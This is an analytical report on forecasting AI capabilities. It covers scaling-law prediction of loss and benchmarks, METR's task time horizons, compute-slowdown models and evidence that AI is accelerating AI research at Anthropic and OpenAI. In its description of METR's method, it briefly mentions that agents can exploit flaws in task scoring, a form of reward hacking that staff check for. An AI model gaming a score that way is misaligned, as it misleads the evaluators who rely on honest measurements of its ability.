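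*Meta Models* (2026) reported a less favorable result for language models, using Delphi, a public series of training runs that share one recipe. It fitted scaling laws to 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and tested them on seven larger runs, the largest with 333 times as much compute. A Hoffmann-type law missed the loss by 0.149 nats on average, about twice the improvement from ten times the compute in the Chinchilla example (though the two losses come from different texts). The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018. A method that fitted the law and then used a neural network to correct its errors missed by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run. So loss is predictable over two or three orders of magnitude of compute, given uniform methods and a carefully chosen formula, neither of which an outsider has when applying Hoffmann's constants to a new model.

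### Predicting benchmark scores

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method predicts how reliably a large model will solve a problem, but only if every smaller model solves that problem at least once in many attempts. It therefore can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller models fail, which is what most forecasts of advanced AI are about.

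One way around this is to give small models hints until some of them succeed, then extrapolate to larger models without hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried this on school mathematics problems and found that some ways of making a test easier don't improve the forecast. If a model's score with hints is a fixed function of its score without them, the hinted score can't add new information.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. They depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem by following the calculation of a score step by step. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over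 words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right option has doubled, in line with a smooth scaling law, but the model now answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the scoring method weakens the link between compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve tests. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed options, and it was lower still when they marked answers as right or wrong.

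Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen (2024) of Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to the scores and training compute of models from different developers, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to ten times as much compute. His average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. An 18-point error can be the difference between a useless tool and a useful one, so his method predicts general ability much better than any particular skill.

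Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. The results also depended on the experimental set-up. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean law in another's, even though both had trained on some of the same text. Lourie and colleagues classified existing curves and did not test forecasts of new models, so 39% is not a forecasting success rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that a simple direct law relates training FLOP to test accuracy. Differences in tasks and training recipes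 probably explain much of the disagreement.

A third approach predicts one test from others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on standard tests and found that a single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors about 97%. Within a family of models with the same training recipe, ability on the general factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

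ability = θ × log(C) + ν.

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. A second equation, an S-shaped curve shared by all families, converts ability into a score on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The laws predicted several abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly, with clearly smaller errors than laws based on compute alone. Using data from weaker models, the laws also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step tasks, although the held-out group contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and GPT-4 alone on the other. The laws are harder to use for forecasting AI timelines because they require a model's scores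 on easier tests. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster must estimate those scores from compute and a guess about its developer's efficiency.

Tests from 2026 confirm that fixed recipes help. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicted the loss on 17 tasks from compute, converted each loss into a score, and averaged the scores. It predicted an overall score of 38.4% for a held-out model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the model scored 38.7%.

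In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used thousands of models from many developers to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models with a given pretraining budget exceed. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models with the same compute kept exceeding the old limit. The check covered only budgets that the earlier models had used, so it shows that the relationship was stable over several months but doesn't test extrapolation to larger runs.

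| Study | Fitted to | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Models with less compute | Up to 10 times the compute | Off by 6 points overall, 18 on single tasks |
| Ruan and colleagues | 47 weaker models | 30 stronger and 20 later models | Smaller errors than from compute alone |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 tasks | No held-out models | Smooth trend on 18 tasks |
| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* | One series of small models | One held-out model | Off by 0.3 points |
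| Zhang and colleagues | Models from one period | Later models with similar compute | Within 2 points of intended coverage on four of six tests |

### From loss to useful work: the Direct Approach

A model can score very differently on tests that seem equally relevant to work. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, but its rating in programming contests was below that of 95% of competitors. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed predicting useful work without benchmarks. Their "Direct Approach", which underlies Epoch AI's interactive model, derives a compute requirement from the scaling law.

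The idea is to ask how much text a judge must read to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each of them is to write any given word, learns L − E nats from each token of human text on average, because that is how much worse the model predicts people than a perfect predictor would. To be 99% sure after starting with no opinion, the judge needs odds of 99 to 1, or ln(99) = 4.6 nats of evidence. The number of tokens required is therefore

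tokens to detect the model = 4.6 / (L − E).

With the corrected constants, L − E for Chinchilla is 0.157, so an ideal judge would need about 29 tokens, roughly a sentence. Now suppose that a model which can write a 10,000-token scientific paper without detection can do a scientist's work. The requirement follows in three steps:

1. L − E must fall to 4.6 / 10,000 = 0.00046, which is 341 times smaller than Chinchilla's.
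2. If the developer divides compute well, L − E shrinks in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β), as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) sets out. The corrected constants give γ = 0.178.
3. Compute must therefore rise by a factor of 341^(1/0.178), or about 1.6 × 10^14, to roughly 10^38 FLOP with the methods of 2022.

The published constants give about 3 × 10^41 FLOP instead, so correcting a fit that looked nearly right for Chinchilla lowers the requirement about 3,000-fold. Both figures come from extrapolating the law at least 14 orders of magnitude beyond the models used to fit it.

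Human judges are less perceptive than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for how much more text a person needs. If people need ten times as much, the permitted gap is ten times as large and the requirement falls about 400,000-fold, to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. This factor affects the result more than any other in the calculation. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022, developers would reach 2 × 10^32 FLOP in 2029 and 10^38 in 2035.

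The argument depends on inferring equivalent work from indistinguishable writing. That inference is fairly convincing for an ideal judge, who would notice every false proof and every result that a competent scientist would not have reported. Suppose an expert would be nearly certain of a paper's key result and the model gives it a probability of 1%. This adds 4.6 nats to the loss, which uses up the model's entire allowance for the paper. But averaged over 10,000 tokens, it raises the loss by only 0.00046, too little to see in a loss reported to two decimal places.

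Passing a human judge is much weaker evidence of ability. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment mistook ELIZA for a person in 23% of games, but that doesn't mean it could do a quarter of what people do. A reader may also fail to notice that the experiments in a fluent paper never took place, so a model could pass the judge without being able to do the research. Adjusting for human judges brings the compute requirement within reach, but it also removes much of the reason to think that meeting the requirement would be enough.

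AI can also do useful work before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's. The corrected law implies that if a developer had spent all of Grok 4's compute on predicting text, an ideal judge could still identify the model's writing within about 100 tokens. Yet models of roughly this generation can complete programming tasks that take people hours. This evidence supports Barnett and Besiroglu's treatment of their figure as an upper limit on the compute needed. It also means that the method can't rule out a much earlier date.

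### What counts as compute since 2024

All these laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting text. Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. The finished model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, which takes more inference compute.

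A forecaster therefore has to count compute that the older scaling laws leave out. Reinforcement learning uses compute both to run the model and to train it, because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, and many attempts may fail. After training, generating an answer takes about two FLOP per parameter per token.

Chinchilla's training compute is enough to generate 4.2 trillion tokens at that rate. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens, total inference compute exceeds training compute after 4.2 billion answers. If the model uses 100,000 reasoning tokens per answer, that happens after 42 million answers, which a popular service could reach in days. An estimate of the compute required must now account for at least pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference per task and the number of tasks.

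Recent releases show how much ability can grow outside pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 gained from extra training on reasoning. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its standard setting and at a setting that lets it use more inference compute. The higher setting moved the model up by 7.8 percentage points relative to the trend across other models. A law based on training compute would predict no difference, since the parameters are identical. The analysis borrows an unusual framework from physics, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

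Zhang and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, models fresh from pretraining score close to the best that later training achieves with the same compute. On hard mathematics and following instructions, they score far below it. This suggests that pretraining compute remains a fairly good guide to what a model knows, but a worse guide to how well it reasons or carries out a request, which matters more for most jobs.

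### Ord's argument and the replies

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that charts of AI agents completing ever longer tasks omit the cost of the work. If agents complete longer tasks partly because developers spend more on each attempt, the extrapolated trend may lead to a system that can do a week's work but costs more than the person it would replace. In other essays in the same series, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that most recent gains in reasoning came from using more compute for each answer, and that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining.

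A developer pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. If a training run costs $400 million and the model answers a billion questions, training costs 40 cents per answer. Spending an extra dollar on inference for each answer would add $1 billion, and another billion questions would add $1 billion more in extra inference.

Reinforcement learning also becomes harder to expand as it grows, because each tenfold increase adds proportionally more to total compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by 9%. Raising it again to 100 increases the total by 82%, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer can take the first step with little extra compute, but the last requires a new generation of data centres. In *The scaling sequence discussion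 thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, with perhaps another tenfold possible after that. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this but argues that Ord overstates both problems. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a task that is too expensive this year may soon be affordable. The evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is also thin. Developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and its successor o3, so poor returns on the first attempts may not be a good guide to later returns.

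Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenges the claim about past gains more directly. It compared the cost of using AI systems with the cost of paying people to do the same tasks. On the longest tasks that each leading model could complete with a 50% success rate, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one model to the next. Longer tasks cost more in total, but paying a person to do them would also cost more. Capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length.

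Redwood's comparison is the better test of whether AI work is becoming unaffordable, and it counts against the view that developers have got AI to complete longer tasks simply by spending more on inference. Epoch AI's point about falling prices concerns catch-up progress, so it is more relevant to when an ability will spread than to when it will first appear. Neither reply removes the limit on how long reinforcement learning compute can grow faster than total compute. Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027 is still open, and he warns that the slowdown might hardly show on tests that ignore cost, because developers can keep raising scores for a while by spending more on each attempt.

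## Forecasting the length of tasks AI can do, and what a compute slowdown would change

Redwood Research's comparison relied on the length of tasks that AI can complete, now one of the most common starting points for AI timelines. METR, a nonprofit research group, introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Because the measure expresses ability in hours of work, forecasters can skip the uncertain steps of predicting loss from compute and test scores from loss. But forecasters who extend the trend assume that whatever has driven it, including compute, will keep growing.

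### How METR measures a time horizon

The method, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for writing and running code, tries each task six times. Staff check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.
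3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's chance of success against human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

If difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes, the curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (50% horizon / human time)^k,

where k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and k is 1. On a one-hour task its odds are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If k were 0.6, its success would fall more gradually with length, and its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

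A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers started each task without any background on it, so their times resemble those of a new hire more than those of someone who knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

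### The trend and its revisions

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but growth in recent years looked faster.

The next table shows how much the choice of period matters. It starts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 320 minutes, and extends each trend to a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours.

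| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | February 2027 |

Part of the faster growth comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR corrected a fitting error in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

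The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so trends that include those years may exaggerate recent progress. Comparing only models with horizons above 30 minutes gives a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days. That is longer than 89 days but much shorter than seven months, although it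 rests on two models with wide error ranges.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Correcting for this could change the doubling time too.

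### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning in May 2026, with its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and the best models now fail few of the current ones. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 16-hour tasks and the set has no tasks longer than that. Its 50% horizon is 64 hours if k is 1 and about 160 hours if k is 0.6, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

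In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and find that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon on tasks that a program can score may therefore be weak evidence of how well models can do research that depends on choosing a good question.

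### Tying horizons to compute

If compute growth slows, a straight extrapolation of the horizon trend will probably be too optimistic. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate by how much in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms.
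2. Developers improve A by running experiments, which use experimental compute E. The speed of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. If β is above 1, each new idea is harder to find than the last. λ measures how much extra experiments help.
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Algorithms therefore settle at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experimental compute.
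4. If training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth rate of the horizon is then

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute.

These growth rates are continuous, meaning they are yearly changes in the natural logarithm. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

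Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With both values, a tenfold increase in research compute lengthens the horizon almost eightfold, because the extra experiments also produce better algorithms. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's record, in which horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

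The experimental support is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family shared the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and training data. But they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened slightly for the largest models.

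Even a perfectly straight line would support only a constant γ. The more important claim is that algorithmic progress would slow if a developer bought fewer chips, and two existing model families can't show whether that is true.

### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues needed a forecast of compute to turn the formula into dates. They estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, excluding the compute it used to serve customers. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projection up to 2030, which The Information published in September 2025, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would improve at its past rate. In the resulting forecast, compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and then more slowly.

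A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability it would arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown:

delay = doublings left when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time).

Suppose horizons double every 7 months until 2028 and every 21 months afterwards. A milestone six doublings away in 2028 then arrives 84 months (seven years) later than it would have without the slowdown, and one two doublings away arrives 28 months later. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more doublings remain before it reaches a given task length, and the delay is longer.

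If the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models is real, each further doubling of the time horizon would need more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues found that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then come seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI's reported compute plans have grown since the paper, which points towards shorter delays. However, a higher level of spending gives only a one-time gain. If compute were twice as high in every future year, every future horizon would be a little under twice as long, which would save less than the time the horizon takes to double. To shorten the delay by several years, OpenAI would have to keep its compute growing fast beyond 2028 and secure the money, chips and electricity, which a spending plan doesn't guarantee.

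Horizons have also grown faster than the forecast's seven-month doubling time implies. If they doubled every 131 days, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay it. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would reach a month around May 2028, with hardly any delay. The seven-year figure is therefore best read as an example of how the calculation works.

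Whitfill and colleagues' proof that γ is constant assumes steady growth in horizons, but METR's revised figures show faster growth since 2023, and no published estimate shows a matching acceleration in training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and attributes the speedup partly to reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it cheaply. Ord reached a similar conclusion. If they are right, horizon growth would again track growth in compute, and the proportional rule would be more useful for the 2030s than for the past two years.

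### What happens if AI does the research

In the compute-slowdown model, experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without more chips. If that happened, the model would no longer apply and the predicted delay could disappear.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of their model that includes human researchers. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one-third, based on an estimate for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers makes little difference because staff numbers grow slowly compared with compute.

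AI agents could increase research labour much faster. Under the extended formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the same pace. A laboratory that doubled its researchers' productivity once would therefore offset only a few months of the slowdown. To remove the delay, AI would have to multiply research labour again every year.

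### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes this feedback from AI to research. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The model projects effective compute year by year from chips, human researchers and AI's own contribution. Predicting when an Automated Coder will appear also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it takes. The original version based this estimate on time horizons, and a mid-2026 update added two alternatives.

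| Evidence | What the forecasters extrapolate | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Horizon as effective compute grows | The horizon of an Automated Coder |
| Coding speed-up | How much faster AI makes engineers | The speed-up today and its rate of growth |
| Revenue | The leading AI developer's annual revenue | Its revenue when an Automated Coder arrives |

The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about one year of progress. But a company can also raise its revenue by using more of its computing power to serve customers, so revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability.

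The group prefers the coding speed-up, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose AI makes engineers u times as fast, so u − 1 is the gain over working without AI. If this gain doubles at regular intervals, then

wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up required − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that the speed-up is 2 today, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

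With the parameters of Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, the full model puts the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thinks this is too confident and gives 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland, a third member, also moves the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the parameters for each method and the group admits that existing views may have influenced the choices.

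All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, which may not happen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. If the companies did slow down, arrival after these dates would not show that the model was wrong.

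### How hard is each further doubling?

The strongest criticism of the group's horizon forecasts came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. In 2025 he examined the calculations behind AI 2027, which gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, is

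4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When another reader changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. Because the forecast hardly responds to the current ability of AI, it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and makes little use of METR's measurements.

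METR's results didn't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also objected that the original forecast treated the 10% figure as certain.

The forecasters expected acceleration. They argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks, and that an AI better than any human should be able to handle tasks of almost any length. But titotal thought long projects might be harder for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

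Lifland accepted several of the criticisms. He removed one argument, let the rate of acceleration vary and agreed that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model. He still disagreed with titotal about how to forecast under this much uncertainty. The rebuilt model of December 2025 also still depended on whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. When one user set every doubling to be equally hard, the model's date for the Automated Coder was as late as 2042.

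In the mid-2026 update, the forecasters called the horizon method's dependence on the shape of the curve a huge weakness, and this was a large part of why they turned to coding speed-up. The new method depends much less on the curve's shape, but it requires an estimate of today's speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey, while a METR experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though a selection effect probably made that result too low. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 with 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, delays the forecast by almost two years. That is far less than the horizon method's shift from the late 2020s to 2042, so the new method is an improvement.

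### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

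This would be a clear break from the proportional rule. Suppose physical compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, so effective compute grew 15-fold. If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, an index that climbs 1.9 times as fast implies that effective compute is growing about 170-fold a year. With physical compute still growing fivefold, algorithms and data would have to improve about 34-fold a year. That is far above the central estimates of frontier progress, which is a reason to take METR's caveats seriously. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

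Outsiders also can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

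Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. The gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why a forecast based on self-reported productivity can be badly wrong.

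Even so, the findings surprised some well-informed observers. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

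OpenAI's figures show a smaller effect on results. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's progress on an internal version of the Epoch index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an acceleration of about 17%, though the two figures cover different models and periods. OpenAI's researchers also said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

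### Real work and benchmark horizons

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides a way to compare METR's horizons with ordinary research work. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

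In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data on real work discredit both METR's trend and the AI 2027 forecasts. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on such work grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicts. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them.

METR's formula for the odds of success can be applied to OpenAI's two task lengths, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints:

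| Real research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so the success curve became flatter. These figures are rough, especially the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But the figures suggest that Naam is right about reliability and about the level of ability, since 2.2 hours is far short of METR's 16. They don't support the view that progress on real work has been slow at every success rate.

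Other evidence points to a gap in quality. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. An Automated Coder has to do the whole job, so its arrival date depends more on the tasks agents still fail than on the average length of those they complete.

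Using AI to do research also creates new demand for chips. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Agents need the same hardware as experiments and training runs. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power each agent needs, but a laboratory that stopped adding chips would have to choose between running more agents and testing their ideas. The acceleration at Anthropic happened while the industry's computing capacity was growing quickly, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration would remain if that growth slowed.

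## Scoring forecasts of AI dates

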